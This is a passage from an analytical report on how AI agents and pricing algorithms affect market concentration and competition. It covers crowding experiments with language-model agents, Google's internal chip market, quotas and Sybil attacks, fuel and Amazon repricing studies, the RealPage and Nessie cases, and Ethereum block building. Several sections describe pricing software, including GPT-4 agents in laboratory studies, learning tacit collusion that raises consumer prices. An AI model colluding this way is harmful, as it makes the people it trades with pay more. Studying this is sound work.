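so a good division would complete eight. The researchers ran this test 24 times with each of five current models. GPT-6 Luna, Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 sent nearly every job to A and completed about six. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite favoured the smaller server and completed 4.88.

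Choosing A was reasonable for an agent that had just learned that A worked. But if eight others choose A, a ninth has a two-in-three chance of success there and would be certain to succeed at B. The agents in each group ran on the same model and read identical prompts, so they had no basis for deciding which of them should go elsewhere. If each had chosen A independently with a probability of 74%, they would have completed 7.4 jobs on average.

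Ezaki and colleagues then gave each agent a number without explaining what it was for. When the nine agents in a group had different numbers, Sol completed 7.25 jobs instead of 6.00, and Gemini 7.25 instead of 5.04. When all nine had the same number, Sol completed only 5.12, because whole groups sometimes moved to B together. Sol chose A about equally often in both cases, so the gain came entirely from agents in the same group choosing differently from one another.

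The remedy depends on the model. Haiku sent every job to A whether or not the numbers differed, but spread the jobs out when given a rule for which numbers should go to B. Telling it how many agents were competing had no effect. Showing spare capacity worked in the freight market because shippers chose one after another, whereas these agents all chose at once.

This crowding concentrates business among suppliers, since the owner of server B earns nothing in a round when everyone chooses A. It does not favour any particular agent, because a lottery decided which six jobs A ran. Haiku still sent every job to A when only six were waiting or when there was a second round before the deadline, but it lost nothing in either case.

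### Google's market for chips

A market can spread demand by raising the price of chips that are in high demand. *Quota Marketplace* (Sivan, Paes Leme and colleagues, 2026) describes the market Google runs for the chips on which its teams train AI models. It allocates several hundred thousand chips and has thousands of daily users. The users are people, but software places the bids, and each bid serves only one team's list of jobs.

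Teams pay with credits that exist only inside the system. Google gives each business unit a market weight, which fixes the unit's total purchasing power. Managers in the unit then give each of its teams an income in credits. If a unit has weight *W* and issues *C* credits an hour, each of its credits is worth *W*/*C* in a common currency. A unit that doubles the credits it issues therefore halves the value of each one and gains nothing over other units.

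A team ranks its jobs by priority. An automated bidder works down the list, estimates what each job will cost and decides how much to offer for each type of chip. Users can set a maximum price for a job, but most rely on the default settings.

About once a minute, the system finds a price for each type of chip at which demand equals supply. A team that wants *d* chips and bids *b* credits receives

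min(*d*, *b*/*p*)

chips at price *p*. Suppose 100 chips are available and three teams want 80, 20 and 50 of them. They bid 60, 30 and 20 credits. At a price of one credit, they get 60, 20 and 20 chips. The second team can afford 30 but needs only 20. If Google takes back 40 chips for an urgent product, the price rises to about 1.83 credits, and the teams get roughly 33, 16 and 11. No manager has to decide whom to cut.

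Prices that changed every minute could make teams start and stop jobs constantly. A team may therefore bid only a rate it could keep paying for the next 120 minutes. For example, a team with 600 credits and no further income could bid at most 300 credits an hour. The rule also prevents a team from spending all its savings in a few minutes to push everyone else out.

Sivan and colleagues compare the market with a conventional pool of similar size, in which managers assign chips to teams in advance. For one popular type of chip, 93% were busy in the market and 75% in the conventional pool. The difference is larger for work the company had prioritized, which occupied about 87% of chips in the market and 42% in the conventional pool, where much of the rest ran whatever work was available. The two pools may have contained different kinds of jobs, so the market may not account for the whole gap.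 The market suits training jobs, which can usually tolerate interruptions, better than services that must always be running.

High occupancy does not show how the chips were divided among teams, and Sivan and colleagues publish no figures on this, so neither a Gini coefficient nor an HHI can be calculated. They do offer a theorem that a team paying *f* times the average price can still buy at least 1/*f* of its fair share of the chips, where its fair share equals its share of all credits. For example, a team that always needs chips at busy times and pays 25% more than average can buy at least 80% of its fair share.

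The theorem assumes that chips are always scarce, that no team is large enough to affect prices, and that teams can predict their needs. Sivan and colleagues say that the long-run average prices teams pay vary less than moment-to-moment prices, which suggests that *f* is often close to 1. But fairness here means that each team gets the share its credits entitle it to, so if Google gave one team half of all credits, that team's fair share would be half of all chips.

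Some business units also have an advantage because they still own chips from before the market existed, and their teams use these first. If a unit owns half of the chips its teams use, its internal price is half the market price. This advantage lasts as long as the old chips do.

Teams can save credits, but savings do not grow as money did in the models of reinvestment, because the chips that credits buy do not produce more credits. Upper limits on bids also stop teams from hoarding credits and then spending a large amount at once. For example, one setting caps a team's bid at a multiple of its income, however much it has saved.

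Savings can still grow in value through a loophole. A business unit could issue many credits, let its teams save them, and then issue far fewer. Each new credit would be worth more, and if the saved credits also rose in value, the unit would have created purchasing power from nothing. Sivan and colleagues describe the possible fixes as either confusing or unfair to teams, and leave the problem open.

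Cumulative advantage is more likely to arise from how managers set teams' incomes. They are supposed to give credits according to impact, and a team with more chips can probably show more impact, so it might receive more credits the following year. Units also pay for their market weight out of their real budgets, so a unit whose products earn more may be able to buy more compute. Testing this would require several years of data on incomes, chips and results.

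### Quotas that grow with spending

An agent that uses an outside company's model may face a quota on its calls to the model's programming interface (API). If the company raises quotas as customers spend more, customers who bought more in the past can buy more now. This would be a form of cumulative advantage, but its effect on market shares depends on the details.

Suppose a provider lets each courier firm spend up to 20% of its past total each month. One firm has spent $10,000 so far and another $1,000, so their quotas are $2,000 and $200. If both use their full quota, their totals a month later are $12,000 and $1,200, which is still a ratio of ten to one. A quota proportional to past spending therefore keeps the ratio the same, while one that rose more than proportionally would increase it.

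A ceiling makes the advantage temporary. If no firm may spend more than $2,000 a month, the smaller one reaches the ceiling after about 13 months, and the two then have equal quotas. The delay could still be decisive if customers and reviews go to the larger firm during those months. The quota would have no effect if neither firm ever needed more than $200 a month.

Establishing cumulative advantage in practice would require knowing how often quotas stop firms from taking work and how quickly the limits rise. A published list of limits can't show this on its own. If a new firm could pay in advance for a higher quota, it would need money rather than a history of purchases.

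### Quotas per agent and per owner

A supplier can divide capacity equally among agents or among their owners. Fernandez (2026) analyses both rules in *Irreducible Governance Structure for Autonomous Agent Systems*. If each of *N* agents has the same quota, an owner running *m* of them gets *m*/*N* of the capacity. Equal quotas for *M* owners limit each owner to 1/*M*, however many agents it runs.

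Suppose four courier firms run ten agents, seven of which belong to one firm. If all of them use their full quotas, the rules give these results:

| Quota | Share of the largest firm | HHI by agent | HHI by owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for each agent | 70% | 0.10 | 0.52 |
| Equal for each owner | 25% | 0.20 | 0.25 |

A supplier that compared only agents would find the first rule perfectly equal and might think the second unfair, but comparing owners would reverse that judgement. Quotas per agent also encourage every firm to start more copies. If all four firms doubled their agents, their shares would stay the same, but the supplier would have twice as many agents to manage.

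Quotas per owner can waste capacity. If the three small firms each need only 10% of it, the large firm's cap of 25% leaves 45% idle, even if that firm has jobs waiting. A supplier can avoid this by applying the cap only when other owners want the capacity. The large firm would then get 70% here too, but without taking any capacity the others want. Equal quotas can also be unfair when owners differ in size, since a firm with 70% of the city's customers may have good reason to run seven of the ten agents.

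Owners can also get around quotas by pretending to be several users, which computer scientists call a Sybil attack. In Fernandez's simulation, one of three owners ran eight agents and the other two ran four between them. With a quota for each agent, the first owner got 66.7% of the capacity, rising to 80% when it ran 16 agents. It got 33.3% in both cases when the quota was set per owner.

The simulation assumed that the supplier knew who owned every agent, which is hard to establish in practice. If the courier firm with seven agents registered each as a separate company, the supplier would see ten owners and give the firm 70% again. Fernandez proves that no rule that ignores ownership can guarantee equal shares for owners. Quotas per owner therefore work only as well as the supplier's identity checks, and registering companies may be cheap.

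**Fair queueing**, in which a supplier serves agents in turn, is an alternative to fixed quotas. It stops a fast agent from taking everything, which can happen when requests are served in order of arrival. In Fernandez's example, an agent sends all its requests a moment before a rival and uses up the whole capacity, although each decision to admit a request is correct. Serving agents in turn still favours owners with many agents, so the supplier can give each agent a weight of one divided by the number of agents its owner runs. The seven agents then share one firm's turn, and over time each of the four firms gets a quarter of the capacity.

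Taking turns can be unfair when needs vary over time. Suppose three couriers share three chips a day for three days. The first needs all three chips on the first day and none afterwards, while the others can use as many as they get every day. If the supplier divides each day's chips equally among those who ask, the first courier gets one chip in total and the others get four each. Sivan and colleagues use a similar example to argue for prices. If the couriers bought chips with equal budgets of credits, the first would spend everything on the first day and get three chips, and the others would get three each later. This requires the couriers to know their future needs well enough to save their credits.

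### Equal starting budgets

Google's managers deliberately give some teams more credits than others. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) considers a market in which every user's agent starts with the same amount of a virtual currency. The agents would bid on their users' behalf for compute, data, specialised tools and places at the front of the queue.

The idea comes from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who used an imaginary auction to work out what an equal division of resources would be. People want different things, so identical bundles would suit few of them. Dworkin's standard is the "envy test", which a division passes if nobody would prefer another person's purchases and leftover money to their own. A courier that works at night could spend its currency on cheap night-time compute, while another paid more for compute during the morning rush. They would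 hold different amounts of compute, but neither would want to swap.

The proposal gives the currency to users rather than agents, so starting more agents doesn't bring a user more money. A user could still get more by registering fake users, so the proposal depends on identity checks as much as per-owner quotas do.

Agents with equal budgets can also end up with unequal shares of computing power because some spend better than others. Suppose two courier agents have 100 credits each, and an hour on a chip costs one credit by day and half a credit at night. Both have work that could wait until night, but only one notices the price difference. It gets 200 hours and the other gets 100, or 67% and 33% of the total. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that more capable agents may bid better and use what they buy more efficiently, and that the auction leaves out people who have no agent or do not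 want one to act for them.

If agents could trade and reinvest, users given a single equal payment would not stay equal for long, for the same reasons as couriers with equal starting capital. Tomašev and colleagues mention releasing and refreshing credits at intervals, which could limit the inequality. They also discuss letting people exchange virtual currency for ordinary money, with regulation to keep the exchange from defeating the currency's purpose. If users could freely buy more of the currency, the richest could outbid the rest from the start.

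## Pricing software in real markets and how the law treats it

Sellers used pricing software for years before anyone built agents on language models, so economists can also study its effects outside the laboratory. Their data mostly cover prices, because sales by each seller are much harder to observe.

### Fuel stations in Germany

Every fuel station in Germany must report price changes within a minute, and apps pass the new prices on to drivers. Pricing software can therefore respond to rivals' prices almost immediately. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) uses these reports to study what happened after machine-learning software for setting fuel prices became widely available in 2017. It measures prices and profit margins but has no data on how much fuel each station sold.

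They also had no list of the stations that used the software, so they inferred adoption from each station's pricing. Clark and Ershov (2023), two of the researchers, describe the method in an article with the same main title. For each station, the researchers found the week when pricing shifted most sharply on each of four measures: the number of price changes a day, the speed of response to rivals, sensitivity to the oil price, and sensitivity to local weather. A station counted as an adopter if at least two of these shifts came within four weeks of each other. About 20% of stations met this test, and most of the shifts came in the summer of 2017.

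Adoption raised margins by about 15%, and the effect was much stronger for stations with local competitors. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose by almost 40% when all of them adopted. An earlier draft by Assad and colleagues (2021) found no change in the average margin of a local duopoly when only one station adopted. When both did, the margin rose by 3.2 cents a litre and the pump price by 4 cents. The effect was large for the stations, but the price increase was modest for drivers, at about 3%, or €2 on a 50-litre tank.

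Margins began to rise only about a year after both stations had adopted pricing software. Each station also became more likely to respond to its rival's price cuts by immediately cutting its own price, but no more likely to follow the rival's price rises. Such retaliation can sustain tacit collusion.

A year is a surprisingly short time for software to learn to raise margins by trial and error. After an abrupt shift in how often fuel stations changed their prices, they did so about nine times a day, or roughly 3,300 times a year, while the trial-and-error programs in the laboratory needed about 600,000 rounds to learn. The fuel software may have learned faster because it trained on historical data first, or something other than learning may have raised the margins.

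### Did the software cause the higher margins?

Assad and colleagues found almost no effect on individual stations when they used an ordinary regression. They consider this estimate misleading because stations chose whether to adopt, and those that did were in denser areas with more competitors. They therefore predicted each station's adoption using an instrumental variable, the share of its brand's other stations that had adopted. They reasoned that a brand's headquarters may subsidise the software or train staff to use it, and does so for reasons unrelated to conditions at any one station.

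The method fails if headquarters made another change at the same time that affected margins. For example, if a brand told all its stations to change prices more often and stop undercutting a particular rival, the stations would show sudden breaks and higher margins, and the study would attribute both to software. The software's supplier is also uncertain. A trade magazine reported that a product from the Danish company a2i Systems had been available in Germany since the summer of 2017, but a2i told the researchers it had never been active there.

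The duopoly result is harder to explain by a new brand policy, which should have had some effect even where only one of the two stations changed. The duopoly estimate also changed little, from 3.4 cents a litre in a first draft (Assad and colleagues, 2020) to 3.2 cents later, while the estimate for an individual adopting station fell from 1.5 cents to 0.8. However, the 2021 draft identified both stations as adopters in only about 100 of nearly 1,300 duopolies. The data end in December 2018, so many of these markets can contribute only a few months of higher margins.

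The draft's only data on market shares is a snapshot of national fuel sales, in which the six largest brands have 84% and the HHI is about 0.14. The snapshot does not show whether stations with the software gained customers. Price data cannot show this either, because margins in a duopoly could rise by 40% whether the two stations kept equal shares or one steadily lost customers.

### When one seller reprices faster

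Software can also raise prices without tacit collusion. *Competition in Pricing Algorithms* (Brown and MacKay, 2023) studies sellers that change their prices at different speeds. It uses hourly prices from five large online retailers, which an earlier version describes (Brown and MacKay, 2021). Some of these retailers updated prices weekly, some daily and some within the hour, according to MacKay and Brown's letter to the British competition authority. The faster retailers reacted to slower rivals' price changes and charged substantially less.

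Their model shows why all prices can still end up higher. Suppose a delivery costs each of two couriers $6. Each gets 100 jobs a day if both charge $6. A courier loses 30 jobs for every dollar it adds to its own price and gains 20 for every dollar its rival adds. If both set prices at the same time, they settle at the competitive price of $8.50.

Now courier A gets software that resets its price every hour, while courier B still changes its price once a week. If B adds a dollar, A's most profitable response is to add 33 cents. A's increase sends about 7 jobs back to B, so B loses 23 jobs instead of 30. B's owner can predict this and chooses a higher price.

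| | B's price | A's price | Jobs a day (B, A) | Profit a day (B, A) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both choose at the same time | $8.50 | $8.50 | 75, 75 | $188, $188 |
| A reacts to B | $8.86 | $8.62 | 67, 79 | $190, $206 |

Customers now pay more at both couriers, although A only picks the best price for itself each hour and never punishes B. A's share of the jobs rises from 50% to 54%, which leaves the HHI at about 0.50. A looks like the cheaper courier to a customer comparing the two, even though it charges more than it did before it had the software.

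The hourly data support the model's account of relative prices, but the shift in sales toward the faster seller is only a prediction. Differences in costs could also explain the price gap, because a retailer with low costs can charge less at any speed and may be more likely to invest in fast software.

It is also unclear whether such an advantage would grow. Courier A earns about $15 a day more than B, or roughly $5,600 a year, which it could put toward another van. But B could buy equally fast software and remove the advantage. Tracking this would require several years of sales data. In Brown and MacKay's model, simple pricing algorithms can make mergers raise prices further, so concentration would matter more in such markets.

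### Price cuts and resets on Amazon

Third-party sellers on Amazon often use repricing tools, programs that adjust a price whenever a competitor's changes. In *Algorithmic Pricing, Price Wars, and Tacit Collusion*, Leon Musolff found that sellers who started using such a tool cut their prices by about 17%, and that prices in the markets they sold in fell by about 10%.

In response to those price cuts, companies that make repricing tools developed "resetting" strategies to escape price wars. They regularly raise a seller's price in the hope that competitors will follow. Musolff found these strategies effective.

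For example, suppose two sellers offer the same kettle for $20, and every 15 minutes one of their programs undercuts the other by 5 cents. After 40 hours, the price reaches $12, the lowest that either seller will accept, and stays there. If one program instead returns to $20 every midnight and the other follows, the price falls only to about $15.20 each day and averages about $17.60. The program that resets first loses sales until the other follows, but it loses fewer at night, when fewer people are shopping.

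Timing may partly explain the difference between the price cuts on Amazon and the higher margins in Germany. Fisher (2025), writing for the American Antitrust Institute, an advocacy group, argues that pricing algorithms lower prices only briefly before raising them. Fisher's claim that no pricing tool could be profitable if it lowered prices under all conditions is less convincing, because a tool that takes customers from rivals can be profitable at lower prices, at least until the rivals have one too. The number of sellers may also matter, since the largest German effect came from markets with two or three stations.

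The software in these studies was not a language model, so the results may not apply to current agents. Language-model agents could reach high prices sooner. In the laboratory, GPT-4 agents raised prices over 300 rounds, which would take about a month at nine price changes a day.

### Landlords and RealPage

Rival sellers may also get their prices from the same program. RealPage, a Texas company, sells software that recommends rents to landlords. Starting in late 2022, renters filed class actions against RealPage and about 50 of the largest apartment owners and operators in the United States. The renters alleged that the software enabled landlords to collude to raise rents (Strupp, 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*).

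According to Strupp, a filing of 15 October 2026 shows that a federal court in Tennessee has approved settlements of these claims. The official settlement website, Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*, lists the fund at $359,925,000. The fund covers people who rented homes in properties licensed to use the software between October 2018 and November 2025. The settling companies also agreed to change their business practices. They deny wrongdoing, and the settlements do not decide whether they colluded.

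Public authorities have brought separate cases. The property manager Willow Bridge has settled with them in a federal lawsuit in North Carolina (Law360, *Willow Bridge Reaches DOJ Deal To End Price-Fixing Claims*). The District of Columbia has agreed to settlements worth $9.3 million with two other landlords (Law360, *DC Inks $9.3M Deals With 2 More Landlords In RealPage Case*).

The alleged arrangement resembles what lawyers call a hub-and-spoke cartel, in which competitors coordinate through a shared supplier instead of with each other. An HHI calculated from landlords' shares would not reveal it, even if one supplier's program set every rent. The German fuel market could have a similar hub, since the study does not show whether neighbouring stations bought the same software. Clark and Ershov therefore recommend that competition authorities take a census of fuel-pricing software.

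### Amazon's Project Nessie

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sued Amazon in September 2023, partly over a pricing program that Amazon called Project Nessie. The FTC alleges that Amazon began testing the program in 2010 and used it to identify products for which other online shops would follow a price increase (Insurance Journal, 2023). According to the complaint, as quoted by GeekWire, the program then raised the price of such a product and kept the higher price if other shops followed. The FTC alleges that the program earned Amazon more than $1 billion in extra profit.

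Amazon responds that the FTC "grossly mischaracterizes" Nessie. The company says it used the program to stop its price matching from pushing prices unsustainably low, and that it abandoned the program several years ago.

If the allegation is accurate, each attempt could have cost very little. Suppose a retailer buys a lamp for $18 and sells 100 a day at $20, for a profit of $200. At $22, it earns the same amount from 50 sales, so it can lose half its customers without losing profit while it waits for rivals to raise their prices. If they do and it sells 90 lamps a day, it earns $360. Such price increases could raise profits for years without changing any seller's market share.

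In 2024, Judge John Chun allowed the FTC's case against Amazon to proceed but dismissed some of the claims that states had added (Fortune, 2024). He found it plausible that Nessie, as the FTC describes it, was an unfair method of competition under section 5 of the FTC Act, according to the law firm BCLP's summary, *The FTC and State Case Against Amazon Highlights Risks and Impacts*. In March 2025, however, he permanently dismissed claims about Nessie under New Jersey and Pennsylvania law. Law360 reports that he found nothing "unconscionable" about a project that matches rivals' price increases.

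The FTC still has to prove its allegations. Rhodes (2026) reports in *Price Fixing* that both sides filed their final pretrial answers on 25 November 2026, and that Chun is due to start hearing the case, without a jury, on 29 March 2027.

The FTC also alleges that Amazon removes a seller's offer from the "Buy Box", an important route to sales on the site, if it finds the seller's product cheaper elsewhere. This part of the case has more to do with concentration, because a rival marketplace that charged lower fees would struggle to attract customers with lower prices if sellers who offered them lost sales on Amazon. The FTC and the states that joined it claim that Amazon's pricing rules cost American consumers more than $11 billion a year, while Amazon says the rules protect customer trust. If Amazon adopted such a rule to keep rivals small, the case would not meet this report's condition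 that no agent seeks power.

### Where competition law stops

Competition law in the United States and the European Union mostly targets agreements between firms (Section 1 of the US Sherman Act and Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union) and abuses by a dominant firm (Section 2 and Article 102). Article 101 also covers looser coordination between firms.

Independent pricing agents may collude without an agreement between their owners or a dominant firm. Suppose four courier firms of equal size each buy a different agent, and the agents begin to collude tacitly. The firms have never contacted one another, and none has more than a quarter of the market. Clark and Ershov concluded in 2023 that a firm would not break competition law in most jurisdictions merely by adopting pricing software on its own, even if tacit collusion followed.

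Even less law covers a fast seller that raises prices by reacting to a slow one. *Dynamic Pricing Algorithms, Consumer Harm, and Regulatory Response* (2022), a law article MacKay co-wrote, treats this as a distinct harm because it arises in competitive markets without collusion.

Concentration is also usually legal when it involves no merger or abuse. A courier that grows from 1% to 90% of a city's deliveries by reinvesting lucky profits has made no agreement with competitors. The HHI thresholds in the American merger guidelines don't apply because the courier never merges.

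Authorities have focused on communication between firms partly because it is hard to prove that collusion caused a high price, and partly because the pricing rules of people who collude tacitly exist only in their heads. Software makes the rules easier to inspect, so some economists have proposed banning particular ones. Regulators could also test a program in simulated markets before firms use it, and flag it if it punishes rivals for cutting prices. In 2018, Germany's Monopoly Commission, which advises the government, suggested changes to consider if evidence of harm emerged. One was to make firms suspected of an infringement prove that their algorithm had not contributed to it. Another was to extend liability to companies that supply the technical expertise.

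Inspecting the code of an agent built on a language model would reveal little about how it sets prices, because the pricing rule is not written there. Testing the agent in a simulated market could still work, but small changes to a prompt affected how high GPT-4 agents set their prices. A regulator would therefore have to test the prompts that sellers use, and repeat the tests whenever a supplier updated the model.

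Section 5 of the FTC Act offers another route, since an unfair method of competition need not involve an agreement. The Nessie trial could clarify how far Section 5 extends, but a ruling about one of the world's largest retailers might not apply to four small couriers.

### California's law on common pricing algorithms

California passed Assembly Bill 325 in October 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It defines a common pricing algorithm as a method, used by two or more people, that relies on competitors' data to influence prices or other commercial terms. The law prohibits using or distributing one as part of an agreement to restrain trade. It also prohibits coercing someone into adopting a price the algorithm recommends.

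The law also makes it easier to sue under California's competition statute. A complaint has to make an agreement plausible, but it no longer needs facts that tend to rule out independent action. This could matter a great deal in software cases, because plaintiffs often cannot see how a program works until a court orders its owner to disclose the details.

New York passed a narrower law in the same month. It applies only to rental housing and targets software that collects data from several landlords and recommends rents to them.

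Applied to couriers, existing law and California's addition give roughly these results:

| What the couriers do | US and EU competition law | California's addition |
|---|---|---|
| Agree to let one program set all their prices | Illegal | Illegal |
| Separately buy the same program, which uses their confidential prices | Depends on evidence of coordination | Easier to bring to court, and illegal if anyone coerces them into using its prices |
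| Use separate agents that learn to match price cuts | Usually legal | No change |
| React faster than a slow rival, so that both prices rise | Usually legal | No change |
| Win 90% of jobs through lower costs | Legal unless the winner abuses its position | No change |

A shared language model is harder to classify. If a hundred couriers in Los Angeles each chose the same model and gave it their rivals' public prices, a court might well treat it as a common pricing algorithm. Even then, the couriers would have broken California's law only if they had agreed to restrain trade or if someone had coerced them into following the model's recommendations.

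## Automated trading, agent-run sales and the firms behind the agents

Programs have traded against one another on stock exchanges and cryptocurrency networks for years, whereas most of the simulations ended after a few dozen or a few hundred rounds. Few of the trading programs use language models, but they compete under rules that a job board for courier agents could easily copy, so they are probably the best guide to how such a market might develop.

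### Racing for an outdated price

Most stock exchanges process messages one at a time, in order of arrival. If a trading firm offers to sell shares at £10.00 and news from another exchange makes them worth £10.01, other firms' programs try to buy at the old price while the seller's program tries to cancel the offer. The exchange carries out the message that arrives first and the others fail, so the race is winner-take-all even when the margin is a millionth of a second.

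Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, measured how often this happens. Ordinary market records leave out failed messages, so they show who won a race but not who lost. The three economists used 2.2 billion messages between trading firms and the London Stock Exchange, including the failed ones. The messages cover 43 trading days in 2015, according to *The Race to Exploit Stock Price Differences between Exchanges*, a summary by the US National Bureau of Economic Research.

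Each of the exchange's 100 largest stocks had about one race a minute. Races most often lasted 5 to 10 millionths of a second, and they made up about 20% of trading volume. Aquilina and colleagues found that six firms accounted for more than 80% of all wins and losses. The HHI of participation was therefore at least 0.11, the value for six equal firms that share 80%. This figure counts losses as well as wins, so it does not show how the six firms divided the profits. The data also cover too short a period to show whether participation was becoming more concentrated.

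An average race was worth only about half a tick (a tick is the smallest step by which a price can change). Aquilina and colleagues estimate that the races add up to about $5 billion a year in stock markets worldwide, or roughly $5 for every $100,000 traded. Other investors pay for this indirectly, because a firm that expects to lose some races protects itself by leaving a wider gap between the prices at which it buys and sells. Eliminating the races would reduce this cost of trading by an estimated 17%. The cost comes from the order-of-arrival rule more than from concentration, since sixty equal firms would have the same reason to race for outdated prices.

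Periodic batch auctions would remove most of the advantage of speed. The exchange would collect orders for, say, a tenth of a second and then match them all at one price. In the example above, several programs would bid for the same shares within that time and would have to outbid one another, which would push the price toward £10.01. Being 5 millionths of a second faster would matter only if the news came so late that the slower program just missed the batch, which would happen about once in 20,000 times. Trading could still become concentrated, because firms with better forecasts could outgrow the rest.

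Language models answer far too slowly for races this short. But courier agents could compete for jobs in slower races, as the agents in Magentic Marketplace did, and how often a slightly faster agent won would then depend on how much random delays varied. If one agent is a tenth of a second faster on average, and both agents' response times have a standard deviation of half a second, the faster one wins only about 56% of races. With a standard deviation of a hundredth of a second, it wins practically all of them.

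### How programs compete to build Ethereum blocks

Ethereum is a public blockchain, a shared record of transactions that many computers maintain together. It adds a new block of transactions every 12 seconds. By December 2025, more than 92.5% of blocks came from an auction between specialised programs, which Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Order Flow Exclusivity and Value Extraction Mechanisms*, describe in detail. It works roughly like this:

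1. Users submit transactions, such as exchanging one digital currency for another. Most go into a public pool that anyone can read.
2. Trading bots called searchers look for profitable trades, for example buying a currency where it is cheap and selling it where it is expensive. They pay to have their trades placed at the right point in a block.
3. Programs called builders combine public transactions and searchers' trades into complete blocks, and bid to have their block added to the chain.
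4. The computer whose turn it is to add a block, called a validator, takes the highest bid. The winning builder pays that bid and keeps whatever else the block earned.

A builder that bids slightly too little earns nothing from that block, and even the highest bidder may not earn much. If all builders had the same transactions and equally good software, competition would push their bids to nearly the full value of a block, and the validators would receive almost all of it.

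Private orders give a builder an advantage in bidding. Suppose the public transactions are worth $50 to any builder, and one builder also has private trades worth $40. Its rivals cannot bid more than $50 without losing money, so it can win with a bid of $51 and keep $39. A courier with a private hospital contract has a similar advantage. Its van is already crossing the city, so it can carry a public parcel for less than a rival that has to make a special trip.

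The owner of a trading bot has good reasons to send its trades to only one builder, since this makes the strategy harder to copy and the builder may refund part of the payment. But the trade goes through only if that builder wins a block. A builder that wins half of all blocks gets one every 24 seconds on average, while a builder that wins 5% takes four minutes, by which time the opportunity has probably gone. Large builders therefore attract private trades, which help them win more blocks.

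### Which advantages lasted

Zhang and colleagues examined 164,249 streams of transactions from September 2023 to August 2025. They measured how much the split of each stream's payments among builders differed from the split across the whole market, using relative entropy, the measure used to compare forecasts in the betting pool. They classified 75 streams as exclusive, and these supplied about 71% of builders' revenue from trading. *Boost+* (2026), which proposes a different way of building blocks, cites earlier research that links concentration among builders to exclusive orders.

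Concentration was steadiest before private orders became so important, when builders competed mainly through better algorithms. Zhang and colleagues argue that a better algorithm gave no lasting advantage because competitors could study the published blocks and copy it. A private agreement with a trading firm is much harder to copy. Their account fits the theory that imitation stops an advantage from growing, and it suggests that courier agents with exclusive customers would be harder for rivals to catch up with than ones with clever software.

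Their claim that the largest builders no longer need exclusive orders is weaker. It relies on the correlation between each builder's market share and its exclusive income. That correlation weakened for the two leaders after October 2024, but this can also happen when market shares stop changing much. More recent data from Rosenmayr and Samadi (2026), in *The State of Ethereum Block Building since 2024, Part II*, suggest that exclusive orders still matter a great deal. Of the seven accounts that paid the most for priority, four seemed to send their trades only to Titan, the largest builder. This is inferred from where their payments ended up, since the agreements are private.

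Builders' shares of blocks show how quickly the market became concentrated. In late 2022, no builder had more than 20%. Zhang and colleagues report that by September 2024, Titan and Beaverbuild together had 87.7%. *The Marginal Effects of Ethereum Network MEV Transaction Re-Ordering* (2025) calculates an HHI of 0.32 for January 2024 to April 2025. An undated snapshot of Rated's live dashboard, *PBS Landscape*, gives the shares after Beaverbuild had almost stopped building blocks under its own name.

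| Period | Largest builders' share of blocks | HHI |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2022 | None above 20% | At most 0.20 |
| September 2024 | Two largest: 88% | At least 0.38 |
| January 2024 to April 2025 | Three largest: 86% | 0.32 |
| After Beaverbuild's exit | Titan 51%, BuilderNet 30%, Quasar 15% | 0.37 |

The share of blocks a builder produces is only a rough guide to how much it earns. In August 2026, Rosenmayr and Samadi reported that Titan built about half of all blocks but received 80–85% of the builders' surplus, the amount left after they pay validators. The HHI of surplus is therefore at least 0.64. Some of this surplus later goes back to the owners of trading bots as refunds, so Titan's profit is smaller than its surplus, and its share of all builders' profits could differ from its share of the surplus.

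As block building has become more concentrated, validators also appear to be getting a smaller share of blocks' value. In mid-2025, Titan kept about 30 cents for every dollar it paid them, and by the following summer it kept more than 80 cents. Its share of the total, before refunds, thus rose from about 23% to 44%. Most other builders kept around 20 cents per dollar.

### New leaders, but little dispersal

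Individual builders have lost their lead several times. One called builder0x69 declined after peaking in 2023, and rsync-builder, once among the three largest, shut down in December 2025. Beaverbuild had about 40% of blocks, the same as Titan, when it decided in 2025 to retire its own builder and join a shared project called BuilderNet. Quasar, a newcomer, won about 15% of blocks in Rated's snapshot. But the HHI is still far above its 2022 level, so a market can replace its leaders without becoming much less concentrated.

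BuilderNet was meant to reduce concentration. Several operators share transactions inside secure hardware, so that no single company controls them. But Rosenmayr and Samadi think the shared system was slower and could not offer the customised services that trading firms wanted. Maestro, which trades for users of the messaging app Telegram, followed Beaverbuild to BuilderNet and then switched to Titan around February 2026. Beaverbuild's largest source of orders began sending its trades to all the main builders. Titan gained most from the reform, which removed its strongest rival.

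Rosenmayr and Samadi argue that Titan's position is not permanent, because trading firms can leave whenever another builder serves them better. Their argument calls for some caution, since their investment firm, Greenfield, has a stake in Titan's parent company. The departures they describe show that customers can leave a builder, but several important customers left for the market leader, so switching has recently increased concentration.

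Builders also lose money on purpose to gain market share, which makes this an imperfect test of markets where no agent seeks power. Around September 2025, they paid validators more than the block was worth for 70–82% of blocks. For a new builder, this may be an ordinary cost of entry, since bot owners will not trust it with private trades until it wins often enough. The motive is less clear for a builder that already leads. Titan increased its subsidies after Quasar and BuilderNet began theirs, perhaps to defend its sales or to keep competitors small, and had stopped paying them by August 2026.

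Changing the auction could reduce the rewards for being slightly ahead. Rosenmayr and Samadi describe one proposal in which the intermediary that passes bids to validators would add compatible transactions from losing builders to the winning block. A builder with a few valuable private trades could then earn something without winning the auction. Ethereum's Glamsterdam upgrade would instead make the auction part of the blockchain's rules. According to Unchained, Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin argues that this does not automatically solve the problem of dominant builders.

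Language-model agents could produce the same pattern wherever the best bidder wins the whole job and private customers help an agent make the best bid. The Ethereum market is unusually prone to concentration, though, because a builder can bid on every block, whereas a courier with ten vans has to decline some jobs. People also negotiated many of the private agreements, so the outcome was not purely the result of software acting alone.

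### Agents that traded their colleagues' belongings

A person's agent may have to bargain over almost anything, unlike the bots on Ethereum, which follow specialised strategies. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), agents built on the company's Claude models bought and sold real belongings for 69 of its employees. Each employee had a budget of $100 and told Claude in an interview what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how they wanted their agent to negotiate. The agents then posted offers and haggled in a workplace messaging app, and nobody could step in until the market closed.

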